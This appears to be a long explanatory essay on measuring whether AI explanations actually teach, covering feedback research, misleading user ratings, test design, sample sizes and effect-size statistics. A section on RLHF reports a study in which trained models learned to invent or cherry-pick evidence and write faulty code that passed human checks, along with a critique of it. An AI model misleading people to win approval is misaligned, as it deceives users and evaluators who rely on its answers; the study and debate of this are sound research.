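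Feedback seemed to help about as much on delayed tests as on immediate ones. Swart and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 on immediate tests and 0.30 on tests taken one to ten weeks later. Only 23 of the 104 comparisons they combined included a delayed test, so this is weak evidence that the benefits of feedback last. In Olney and colleagues' biology trial, by contrast, the benefit of tutoring roughly halved within two weeks.

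### How much help to hold back

More explanation doesn't always help a student more. If a tutor supplies every step, the student has nothing to work out, but with too little explanation the student gets stuck. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University called this the *assistance dilemma*.

People who argue about teaching methods often favour either direct instruction or discovery learning. LearnLab takes the view that researchers should measure how much help works best for a given goal and a given level of student knowledge, rather than expect either side to win. This is a sensible programme, but it can't yet tell an evaluator how many hints, for example, a beginner in algebra should get before seeing the answer.

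People learn by explaining things to themselves, which is one reason to hold back part of an explanation. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues listened to students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in physics. The students who later solved problems well had explained the steps to themselves much more than the others had. But better students may simply explain more, so in 1994 Chi and colleagues ran an experiment in which they asked one group of eighth graders to explain each line of a text on blood circulation as they read it, and another group to read the same text twice. The group that explained learned more, and the students who explained the most did especially well on hard questions whose answers the text only implied.

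A meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) confirmed the pattern. Across 69 effects, prompting people to self-explain had an average effect of 0.55 on learning. Elaborated feedback has about the same effect, but the comparison groups differ, so the similarity doesn't show that a prompt can replace an explanation. We also can't add the two numbers to estimate the effect of an AI that does both. One may even reduce the benefit of the other, since Silke Schworm and Alexander Renkl reported in 2002 that students studying solved problems explained less themselves when the materials included explanations.

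The right amount of help also depends on what the person already knows. In an experiment by Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues (2001), trade apprentices who were new to a topic learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. As they gained experience, this advantage disappeared, and eventually solving problems worked better. Researchers usually explain this *expertise reversal effect* by saying that an example gives beginners a method they lack. Someone who already has a method must still read the example and match it against what they know, which takes effort and teaches them little. Swart and colleagues similarly suggest that feedback that repeats the text may just burden skilled readers, but they couldn't test this because most studies did not report reading levels.

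The reversal does not always appear. In one later comparison of four kinds of teaching material, worked examples took the least time and mental effort, but they helped learners with little prior knowledge no more than learners with a lot. The reversal also seems to conflict with Kluger and DeNisi's finding that feedback works better on familiar tasks. But they combined feedback of every kind and measured performance, whereas research on expertise reversal compares amounts of guidance and measures learning.

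An evaluation that averages over all users can therefore hide opposite effects on beginners and experts. Suppose an explanation raises beginners' scores by 0.4 and lowers experts' scores by 0.2. In a sample with twice as many experts as beginners, the average effect is zero.

### Four replies to one algebra mistake

A student is asked to solve 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1. The student multiplies out the bracket, writes 5 − 2x − 6 = 1 and gets x = −1. The mistake is in the sign of the 6: minus two times minus three is plus six, so the line should be 5 − 2x + 6 = 1, which gives x = 5. An AI could reply in any of these ways:

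| Reply | What the student reads | Average effect of this type of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Incorrect." | 0.05 |
| B | "Incorrect. The answer is x = 5." | 0.32 |
| C | Reply B, plus: "The −2 multiplies both terms in the bracket, and −2 times −3 is +6, not −6." | 0.49 |
| D | Reply C, plus: "Now solve 7 − 3(x − 2) = 1." | No average available |

The averages come from Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen and are useful for ranking the replies. They describe sets of questions with feedback on the answers, so they are not a reason to expect one reply to raise a test score by half a standard deviation.

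Reply A tells the student that there is a mistake somewhere. This may be enough for a student who knows the rule and slipped. They can put −1 back into the equation, see that the left side comes to 13 instead of 1, and go through the lines again. Finding the slip themselves also gives them practice in checking their work, which they would miss if the AI pointed to the sign. The same reply gives almost no help to a student who believes that −2 times −3 is −6, because every line will still look right to them.

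Reply B gives that student the answer, 5. Some students will work backwards from it and discover the rule, and others will just copy it down. The only way to tell which students learned the rule is to have them solve a new equation.

Of the first three replies, Reply C should help students most with new equations, because it explains the rule. Feedback also had larger effects in mathematics, the subject here. But a student who made a careless mistake already knows everything in the reply, and may learn less from reading it than from looking for the mistake.

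I expect reply D to work best for a student who doesn't know the rule, though no meta-analysis here isolates the effect of adding a new attempt. The evidence is indirect. Anania's tutored students did much better on the second quiz, after correction, than on the first, and research on self-explanation suggests that people learn more when they have to do something with the material. The new equation also shows whether the explanation worked. Its solution is x = 4, and a student who makes the same sign mistake will get x = 0 and needs a different explanation. The first explanation is still on the screen, so this doesn't test whether the student can solve the equation unaided.

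The AI could also ask the student to explain why the 6 is positive before starting the new equation, or suggest checking the answer by substitution. Suggesting the check would make the reply more like what Wisniewski and colleagues called high-information feedback. If the reply opened with "Great effort, you're clearly talented at maths!", it would be closer to the kind of feedback that Kluger and DeNisi found less effective.

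### A checklist for replies

The research supports a short checklist for an AI that responds to someone's work:

- Does the reply explain why the answer is right or wrong? This has the best support, especially if the goal is to solve new problems.
- Does it comment on the work and not on the person? The evidence is good for performance in general but thinner for learning.
- Does it leave the user something to do, such as explaining a step or trying a new problem?
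- Does it avoid interrupting someone who is still reading? The evidence here is mixed.
- Does the amount of help suit what this user already knows? An evaluator can't answer this from the reply alone and needs to see the user's earlier attempts.

Some of these features are harder to judge than they look. In Swart and colleagues' meta-analysis, coders agreed least on whether feedback came during or after reading. Their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wisniewski and colleagues' coders reached at least 0.81, on a similar scale, for every feature they recorded. A team that uses the checklist should have two people rate the same replies separately before relying on the results. Whether a language model could do the rating is a separate question.

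The items should not become points that add up to a score. The average effects might suggest weights, but the studies behind each average disagree too much, and we can estimate by how much from the confidence intervals that Wisniewski and colleagues report. Half the width of a 95% interval is roughly 1.96 times the standard deviation of the effects, divided by the square root of their number. Working backwards gives the spread for each type of feedback:

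$$\text{corrective: } \frac{0.08}{1.96}\sqrt{238} \approx 0.63 \qquad \text{high-information: } \frac{0.165}{1.96}\sqrt{42} \approx 0.55$$

Now pick one effect at random from each group. If both groups follow a bell curve, the chance that the corrective feedback did better is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.99 - 0.46}{\sqrt{0.63^2 + 0.55^2}}\right) \approx 26\%$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Some of the spread is just noise from small samples, but removing it only lowers the figure to about 24%. So even with the largest difference in averages that this research has to offer between two kinds of informative feedback, the poorer kind comes out ahead about one time in four.

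This compares studies with different learners and subjects, so it doesn't show how likely a fuller reply is to be worse for the same person. But a score based on the text of a reply ignores those same differences. Reply C would get the same score whether the student had never learned the sign rule or had just been careless. The checklist is more useful for finding weak replies, such as bare verdicts and compliments, before a trial, and for working out afterwards why an explanation failed.

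## Why user ratings do not show understanding

Asking users whether an explanation worked is easy, but their ratings don't reliably show whether they understood it. Chatbots collect ratings with a thumbs-up button, and researchers ask people to rate statements like "I understand how the model works" from one to five. These ratings sometimes rise and fall with test scores, but in some careful experiments the two moved in opposite directions. A developer who has only the ratings can't tell which case applies, and so still needs a test.

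### Students who learned more and felt they had learned less

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching physics. They randomly split 149 Harvard students into two groups for two classes. In the class on balanced forces, one group listened to a lecture and copied down the solutions as the instructor worked through sample problems. The other group tried each problem in small teams while the instructor walked around to help, and then got the same solution. For the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Both groups had the same slides and handouts, so the main difference was whether students tried a problem before seeing how to solve it.

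At the end of each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test. One of the researchers had written the test from a list of learning objectives, without seeing the teaching materials. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher when they had tried the problems themselves than when they had listened to a lecture, but they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

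The students seem to have judged their learning by how smoothly the class went. In interviews, 15 of 17 described the active class as disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively, which mostly meant clearly and with a good flow, rated their own learning about half a standard deviation higher. Once the researchers accounted for students' views of the instructor, the teaching method no longer predicted how they rated their learning. The researchers also cite an experiment in which students who watched a five-minute video of a halting lecturer expected to remember less than students who watched a fluent one, but remembered as much. This is a problem for ratings of AI explanations, because language models write fluently whether or not the explanation is good.

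Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, used nearly the same design with 146 medical students, but this time the ratings matched the test results. The students learned about high blood pressure and heart traces, either from a lecture on patient cases or by discussing the same cases in teams. The table shows the difference between active classes and lectures in both experiments, in standard deviations.

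| Students | Test score | Feeling of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Physics students (Deslauriers and colleagues) | +0.46 | −0.56 |
| Medical students (Boedeker and colleagues) | +0.27 | +0.56 |
| Medical students with above-median grades | +0.05 | +0.48 |
| Medical students with below-median grades | +0.48 | +0.64 |

How much the students struggled may explain why the results differ. The medical students discussed each question for only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, and they had already worked in teams in their first year. The physics students had to work on problems they didn't know how to solve. Ratings may therefore be safer for comparing explanations that require about the same effort, though neither experiment tested this.

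Even the medical students' ratings would have been misleading about which students the active class helped. Students with good grades felt they had learned much more from it, but their scores barely changed. Nearly all the benefit went to the weaker half of the students, whose ratings did not differ significantly.

In the physics experiment, ratings matched scores better among students who already knew more physics. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that beginners rely on fluency because they don't know enough to judge what they have learned. If so, ratings are least reliable from the people who most need an explanation, such as a patient asking an AI what a positive mammogram means.

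These were single lessons, but a survey of whole courses found a pattern similar to the physics result. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. The courses may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

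### Confidence falls when people have to explain

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand everyday devices until they have to explain them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure, in which participants first learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, including zippers and can openers, and then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of them work. When they rated those four again, their ratings dropped. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and later studies also found it in experts and children.

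People seem to overestimate their understanding partly because they mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. Someone who has just read about mammograms may remember the term "false positive" and feel that they understand the result, but be unable to work out how many false positives to expect in a different clinic. People also know immediately whether they can name a country's capital, but are much less sure what a complete explanation of how a zipper works would include. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone else is doing the explaining, as in an online video.

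AI assistants could also lead users to overestimate their understanding. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. A user who can always ask again might count some of the AI's knowledge as their own. If this conjecture is right, ratings collected during a chat would be especially doubtful.

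A rating also depends on how the question is worded, so two teams could get different ratings for the same explanation. When asked how well they understand how a wireless speaker works, people who can pair it with a phone may rate that ability instead of their understanding of radio waves. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports that people rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about the mechanism.

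Asking users to explain the topic before rating their understanding would probably make the ratings less inflated, but not precise. Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of their understanding, so part of the drop must be a general loss of confidence and not the discovery of a particular gap.

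### Ratings of explanations about AI models

The same illusion affects people who read explanations of an AI's predictions. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people without technical training to imagine lending money through an online platform. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. The researchers observed 40 people using this display and repeated the study online with 107 more. Participants felt they understood the AI less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

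Each explanation in the study covered one borrower, but participants had to work out how the AI behaved in general. This is hard because facts about a borrower can interact. A bad credit record might greatly raise the estimated risk for one borrower but hardly change it for another who differs in some other way. Someone who has seen the first case may feel they have learned a rule and then predict the second wrongly. Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took such displays at face value.

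*Can AI Help Explain AI?* measured perceived understanding and trust with one statement each. The 128 participants rated both statements after looking at each of seven charts, with and without an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanations, ratings rose by 0.35 points for perceived understanding and 0.26 for trust. These gains do not show that participants understood more, because nobody had to predict a new case, find an error or decide whether to follow a bad prediction.

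Nearly all of the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding. People may have trusted the AI more because they understood it better, but the researchers acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could also have created an illusion of understanding, and their data can't distinguish the two. They recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of whether people rely on the AI's predictions, especially when the stakes are high.

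The explanations give some reason to doubt the ratings. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so its explanation of a chart for finding faulty circuit boards ended with a statement that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone understand how it works. Perceived understanding rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points, though the extra sentence may not have been the cause, because the chart was also one of the hardest to understand without help.

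*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students and found no clear difference between AI and human feedback in students' performance or in how favourably they viewed the feedback. Compared with human feedback, the estimated effect of AI feedback was 0.25 standard deviations for performance (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60) and −0.20 for perception (−0.67 to 0.27). Either difference could be zero or have the opposite sign, so the paper is not clear evidence that ratings and performance point in opposite directions.

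### Longer explanations make wrong answers more believable

Users can't always tell from an explanation whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with an AI's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In one experiment, with 179 participants, they varied the length of the explanations. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

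Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, but no better at telling which were right. The researchers measured this by how often a correct answer got a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.50. The result was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies, a difference that could easily be chance.

The study used old models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o), and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that were hard for them. Current models would make fewer mistakes on the same questions, so readers would less often be wrong to accept their answers. But the effect of length comes from readers, and there is no obvious reason for it to disappear when the models improve.

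The wording of an explanation can also help people judge it. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were less confident in the AI's answers when it expressed doubt. In cases where the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, they were better at telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions still didn't improve. They could see that the AI was probably mistaken, but didn't know enough to find the right answer themselves.

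### How training on preferences can reward the feeling of clarity

Developers also use people's judgments to train language models. The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in its standard form it has three steps:

1. People compare two replies to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each new reply a score.
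3. The developer trains the language model to produce replies that get higher scores.

None of these steps measures what a reader can do after reading the reply. If people prefer explanations that feel clear, the reward model will score those explanations highly, and the language model will learn to write more of them. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check", because it scores replies on how good they look to people, not on whether they solve the problem.

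The physics experiment can illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose an AI can either show a worked solution or ask the user to try the problem first. Assume that ratings favour the worked solution by 0.56 standard deviations, that test scores favour trying first by 0.46, and that people choose whichever they would rate higher. If the two ratings follow independent bell curves, the share who choose the worked solution is

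$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 65\%$$

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The reward model learns that the worked solution is usually the better choice. A language model trained only to maximise the score would then give a worked solution every time, not 65% of the time. A modest preference would become a uniform habit, and the average user would lose the 0.46. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, so the real shift would probably be smaller.

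Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people up to three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program. After training, the share of answers people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. With one of the reward models for story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the stories, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people tended to run.

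Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for story questions never saw the stories. The language model saw only a short opening excerpt, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound convincing instead. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the problem disappeared. They corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human judges.

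They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how much it matters when developers train on the judgments of hired annotators. They write that training on feedback from ordinary users is different and has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

The experiment's reward model had no access to the story, so it could reward only what sounded plausible. This flaw resembles the position of users who ask for an explanation of an unfamiliar topic, since they often can't check it either. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about training with well-informed judges, but a reasonable warning about training on beginners' thumbs-up ratings. Better-informed judges would solve only part of the problem, because an expert can confirm that every sentence about the mammogram is true and still not know whether a patient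 could use the explanation to solve a new problem.

### What ratings are good for

People who dislike an explanation may stop reading and learn nothing from it, and a test given only to those who finish would miss them. Deslauriers and colleagues worry that students who wrongly believe they aren't learning will put in less effort and so learn less. They also report that a third of instructors who try active teaching go back to lecturing, many because students complain. An AI tutor that asks good questions but annoys its users could be abandoned too. Ratings can give an early warning of this, and they take users only a few seconds.

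A low rating doesn't always mean the explanation should change. In a later physics course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why active learning can feel unproductive even when it is working. By the end of the semester, over 65% of the students said they felt better about its effectiveness. The course had no comparison group, so some students might have changed their minds anyway. But an AI that asks users to try a problem first could easily explain why in a sentence.

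Ratings are also a sensible way to choose between two explanations that lead to equally good test results, and users' comments can show which sentence confused them. Ratings shouldn't be used to choose between an explanation that gives the answer and one that makes the user work it out, because the physics students' ratings were misleading in that kind of comparison.

Another use is to find people who are confident and wrong. Someone who knows they haven't understood can ask again, while someone who feels sure has no reason to. Suppose 100 people read each of two explanations of the mammogram result, say whether it was clear, and then try the clinic problem without help. The numbers here are invented:

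| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, and solved the problem | 45 | 55 |
| Clear, but failed the problem | 35 | 5 |
| Unclear, but solved the problem | 5 | 5 |
| Unclear, and failed the problem | 15 | 35 |

A does better on ratings, 80 to 60, but B does better on test scores, 60 to 50. The second row shows a larger difference, with A leaving 35 people who would confidently misread the next test result and B leaving five. To count these people, an evaluator must collect both the rating and the score from each person, and should ask for the rating before anyone learns whether their answer was right.

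## How to design the test and read its result

The mammogram example tests people with a single clinic problem, which anyone could get right by luck. A proper evaluation needs more questions and a comparison group for the AI's users, and the evaluator needs to write down how they will interpret the scores before collecting any. Suppose an evaluator wants to find out how well an AI explains positive medical test results.

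### Writing the questions

The evaluator first states the skill as something a person does, such as "given how common a disease is and how often the test errs, work out how likely a positive result is to be right". A goal like "understands medical tests" is too loose, because the evaluator could look at the scores and then count whichever questions went well. Someone who hasn't read the AI's explanations should write the questions from this statement, as one of the researchers did in the Harvard physics experiment. Otherwise the questions may repeat the AI's wording, and users could answer by recognising a phrase.

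People take one form of a test before the explanation and another after it. The forms match question by question, with the same kinds of problem but new numbers and settings, because some people would remember repeated questions. Half of each group takes form 1 first and the other half takes form 2 first, so any difference in difficulty cancels out. Otherwise, higher scores on an easier second form would look like learning. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) swapped forms in this way to compare AI tutors with human ones.

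A trial run with a few dozen people helps to get the difficulty right. If most of them already answer 18 of 20 questions correctly, even a very good explanation can add only two more correct answers.

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark, but with five options, blind guessing shrinks everyone's measured gain by about a fifth. Someone who guesses blindly gets one question in five right, so if an explanation then teaches them the answers to five such questions, their score rises by only four. PhysPort's *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories*, a guide for physics teachers, advises that guessing does little harm because it raises the scores before and after a lesson alike and so cancels out, but the example shows that it cancels out only partly. The smaller gain doesn't favour either of two explanations, and asking people to type in a number avoids the problem.

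The test should include near-transfer and far-transfer questions. A near question keeps the method and changes the details, for example to a scanner that looks for faulty brake parts. A far question needs a different method, for example to work out how low the false-positive rate would have to be for a positive mammogram to be more likely right than wrong. Of 1,000 women, 9 have cancer and test positive, so fewer than 9 of the 990 healthy women could test positive, and the false-positive rate would have to fall from 9% to below about 0.9%. Someone who has memorised the steps of the original calculation can answer the near question but will probably get stuck on the far one. Scoring the two kinds separately shows whether people learned more than those steps.

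### Choosing the comparison groups

After the first test, a computer assigns people to groups at random. If people could choose, the more motivated ones might pick the AI, and the evaluator would attribute to the AI gains that came from their motivation. Random groups can still differ by chance, especially small ones. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose groups were half a standard deviation or more apart at the start, because they thought no statistical adjustment could correct for so large a gap.

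Each possible comparison group answers a different question about the AI:

| What the comparison group gets | What it means if the AI's users score higher | Error this group prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No help, just an unrelated video of the same length | People learned something from the AI | Crediting the AI with what people gain from taking a similar test twice |
| A textbook passage on the topic | The AI teaches more than ordinary reading | Crediting the AI for information that people could easily have read elsewhere |
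| Practice alone, with correct answers but no explanations | Explaining adds something to practice | Mistaking the benefit of solving problems for the benefit of the explanation |
| A person's explanation of the same topic | The AI explains better than this person | Assuming that the AI matches a teacher because both do better than nothing |

Few teams have the resources to run all four comparison groups. A team that can run only one should usually choose the group that reads a textbook passage, since most people would read something similar if they didn't have the AI explanation. All groups should spend about the same time on the topic, or the result may only show that more study helps.

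### Taking the AI away and testing again later

Everyone takes the second test with the chat closed and the explanation out of sight. If people could still consult the AI, their scores would partly measure how well the AI solves the problems. A supervised room is the most reliable way to enforce this. With remote participants, the evaluator can at least record how often they leave the test window.

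A third form of the test, given a few weeks later, shows how much people retained. In Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's experiment, the formula lesson looked quite successful on the immediate test, but most of its benefit had disappeared five weeks later.

Some people won't come back for the later test, which can distort the result. If A's weakest readers stay away, A's average rises even though nobody has learned more. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016) describes the same problem in physics courses at some American community colleges, where as many as half the students drop out. The evaluator should report how many people returned from each group and compare the first-test scores of those who did.

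### Two checks for acceptance

Test scores show what people can do, but not whether they would notice a bad explanation. To test this, the evaluator can show each person ten more explanations, five of them with a planted mistake, and ask them to mark any wrong steps. A flawed explanation of the clinic problem might read smoothly until the last line, which concludes that a positive result is 90% likely to be right because 180 of the 200 ill patients test positive. A reader who has learned the skill will check how many healthy patients also test positive.

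False alarms count too, because someone who marks all ten explanations as wrong catches every flawed one without understanding anything. A simple score is the percentage of flawed explanations a person marks as wrong minus the percentage of sound ones. Marking everything scores 100 − 100 = 0. Catching four of the five flawed explanations and wrongly marking one of the five sound ones scores 80 − 20 = 60.

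This check measures whether people can find mistakes if they are told that some explanations are wrong, and whether they notice mistakes unprompted if they aren't, which is closer to how they normally use an AI. The evaluator has to correct every planted mistake before people leave, especially on a medical topic. Those corrections also teach people, so the check should come after the last test.

The other check compares confidence with accuracy. For each answer on the test, people say how likely it is to be right, from 0 to 100%. If their ratings average 75% but they get 55% of the questions right, they are overconfident by 20 points. But a person who says 60% every time and gets 60% right can't tell which answers to double-check. The evaluator should also calculate how often people were more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, as Steyvers and colleagues did for people's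 trust in an AI's answers.

### How many people the test needs

To compare two groups, the evaluator needs about this many people in each:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size *d*, which is called its *power*. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

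| Effect size to detect | People per group | What the effect size describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | Bloom's claim for tutoring |
| 0.79 | 26 | VanLehn's average for human tutors |
| 0.37 | 115 | The average of 96 randomised tutoring studies |
| 0.2 | 393 | Tutoring software compared with reading the same explanations |

The formula is an approximation and gives slightly too few people. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives 176 people per group for an effect of 0.3, where the formula gives 175. The error matters more in tiny groups. For *d* = 2, an exact calculation gives six people per group, while the formula gives four.

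A developer who expects a large effect will recruit too few people to find a small one. With 26 people per group, a trial has only about an 11% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. The measured difference would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect by a factor of nearly three or more.

Planners often expect a larger effect than their trial finds. Adrian Simpson, in *Princesses are bigger than Elephants*, examined 32 reports on trials funded by the Education Endowment Foundation, a British organisation that promotes evidence-based teaching. None found an effect as large as the smallest one its planners had aimed to detect, and the average was under two-fifths of that size. Detecting an effect two-fifths as large takes about six times as many people, so it is safer to plan for the smallest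 difference that would change a decision than for the difference the developer hopes to see.

### An invented trial of two explanations

All the numbers in this example are invented. Explanation A shows the whole mammogram calculation. Explanation B shows the first half, then prompts readers to finish the calculation before it shows the answer. The evaluator decides that an effect of 0.3 would be large enough to matter and randomly assigns 175 people to each explanation.

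| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before, out of 20 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Average score after, without help | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Standard deviation of scores after | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average rating for clarity, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

B's effect size compared with A is

$$d = \frac{12.2 - 11.0}{4} = 0.30$$

Its standard error, which measures how much *d* would vary from one such trial to another by chance, is

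$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{d^2}{4n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{175} + \frac{0.09}{700}} \approx 0.11$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about 0.09 to 0.51. B's lead is 1.2 questions, with an interval from about 0.4 to 2.0 questions.

*Normalized gain* is the share of the possible improvement that a group achieved:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score before}}$$

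Both groups could have gained 12 questions. A's readers gained 3 of them (0.25) and B's readers gained 4.2 (0.35).

B is the better explanation for teaching this skill, and the evaluator should choose it even though users rated A as clearer. But the interval is wide, and at its lower end B's advantage would be too small to matter much. The advantage is also an average, and if we pick one reader of each explanation at random, the reader of B does better only about 58% of the time. The later test might also change the conclusion.

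The trial compared two texts, so it can't show that asking readers to finish a calculation generally helps. B may have had a better first paragraph. With more readers, the evaluator could measure the difference between these two texts more precisely, but would learn nothing about other explanations. To judge a style of explaining, or the AI system as a whole, the evaluator needs many explanations on different topics.

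B's lower rating could still be a sign that ordinary users will stop reading it partway through. The evaluator could check by counting how many of them finish each explanation.

### Making use of the first test

Suppose B's readers had happened to start at 8.4 instead of 8.0 and still finished at 12.2. Part of their lead would then come from their higher starting score. Subtracting each group's first score from its second would reduce the lead from 1.2 questions to 0.8. That overcorrects, because people who do unusually well on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next.

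The usual method, *analysis of covariance*, estimates from the data how much of a head start lasts. It fits this equation to everyone's scores:

$$\text{score after} = a + b \times \text{score before} + c \times \text{group}$$

*Group* is 0 for readers of A and 1 for readers of B, so *c* is how much higher B's readers score on the second test than A's readers who had the same first score. The slope *b* is how many extra points on the second test go with one extra point on the first. If *b* is 0.6, B's head start of 0.4 points accounts for 0.24 points of its lead on the second test, and the adjusted lead is 1.2 − 0.24 = 0.96 points.

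Adjusting for first-test scores helps even when the groups start with equal averages, because it removes the differences in later scores that the first test predicts. In five studies for which Kulik and Fletcher could calculate it, the median correlation between scores before and after was 0.60. At that correlation, the first test accounts for 0.60² = 36% of the variation in later scores. The other 64% remains as noise, so 112 people per group give about the same precision as 175 would without the adjustment.

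The effect size should still use the unadjusted standard deviation. With this correlation, the adjusted standard deviation is 4 × √0.64 = 3.2, and dividing by it would raise B's advantage from 0.30 to 0.38 even though nobody had learned more. Kulik and Fletcher follow the usual expert advice and use the unadjusted standard deviation.

A report that gives only *d* can also be misleading when the researchers compared a single group's scores before and after. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) defines *d* this way, as is common in research on physics teaching. For B's readers it would be 4.2/4 = 1.05. That figure includes any gain from having already taken a similar test, and it can't show that B did better than A or a textbook.

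### What normalized gain adds

Normalized gain became popular because it seemed to allow fair comparisons between classes that start at different levels. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, used it to compare 62 introductory physics courses taken by a total of 6,542 students. The average normalized gain was 0.23 in the 14 traditional courses and 0.48 in the 48 courses where students worked actively and got immediate feedback. Courses with higher starting scores had smaller raw gains, but normalized gain had almost no correlation with starting score (0.02).

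Hake noted that the gap between the two kinds of course was nearly two standard deviations, similar to Bloom's gap between one-to-one and large-group teaching. But the two results are not comparable, because Hake used the standard deviation of course averages, which vary much less than individual students' scores. Hake also relied on instructors to send in their data, and acknowledged that disappointing results were less likely to reach him.

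Later researchers disagree about whether normalized gain is a fair measure. According to *Effectiveness of flip teaching on engineering students' performance in the physics lab* (2020), Nissen and colleagues found that it favours groups with high starting scores. Coletta and Steinert reply that Nissen and colleagues left out a relevant variable, and that the bias disappears in a more careful analysis. A randomised trial largely avoids the dispute because its groups tend to have similar starting scores. When two groups start at the same level, the one with the higher later score always has the higher normalized gain.

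In a trial like this one, normalized gain is mainly useful for describing the result, because "Readers learned about a third of what they were missing" is easier to picture than an effect size. The evaluator should calculate it from group averages rather than by averaging individual gains, because one person's small drop can cancel out several people's improvements. Someone who goes from 19 to 18 out of 20 has a normalized gain of −1, which offsets the gains of three people who each went from 8 to 12. McKagan and colleagues report that the results of the two methods can differ by as much as 10%, and that in many papers it is unclear which one the researchers used. Researchers also use *g* for both normalized gain and one version of the effect size, so it is best to write the name out.

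### Showing that two explanations work equally well

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't support the claim, which developers often want to make, that their AI teaches as well as a person. A small trial will miss most real differences. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them had inferred this from a non-significant result.

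An *equivalence test* requires positive evidence that the difference is small. The evaluator first decides which differences would be too small to matter, for example anything between −0.25 and 0.25 standard deviations. The data rule out larger differences, and the groups count as equivalent, if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside those limits. The interval is 90% because the evaluator runs two tests, one for each limit, each with a 5% risk of error.

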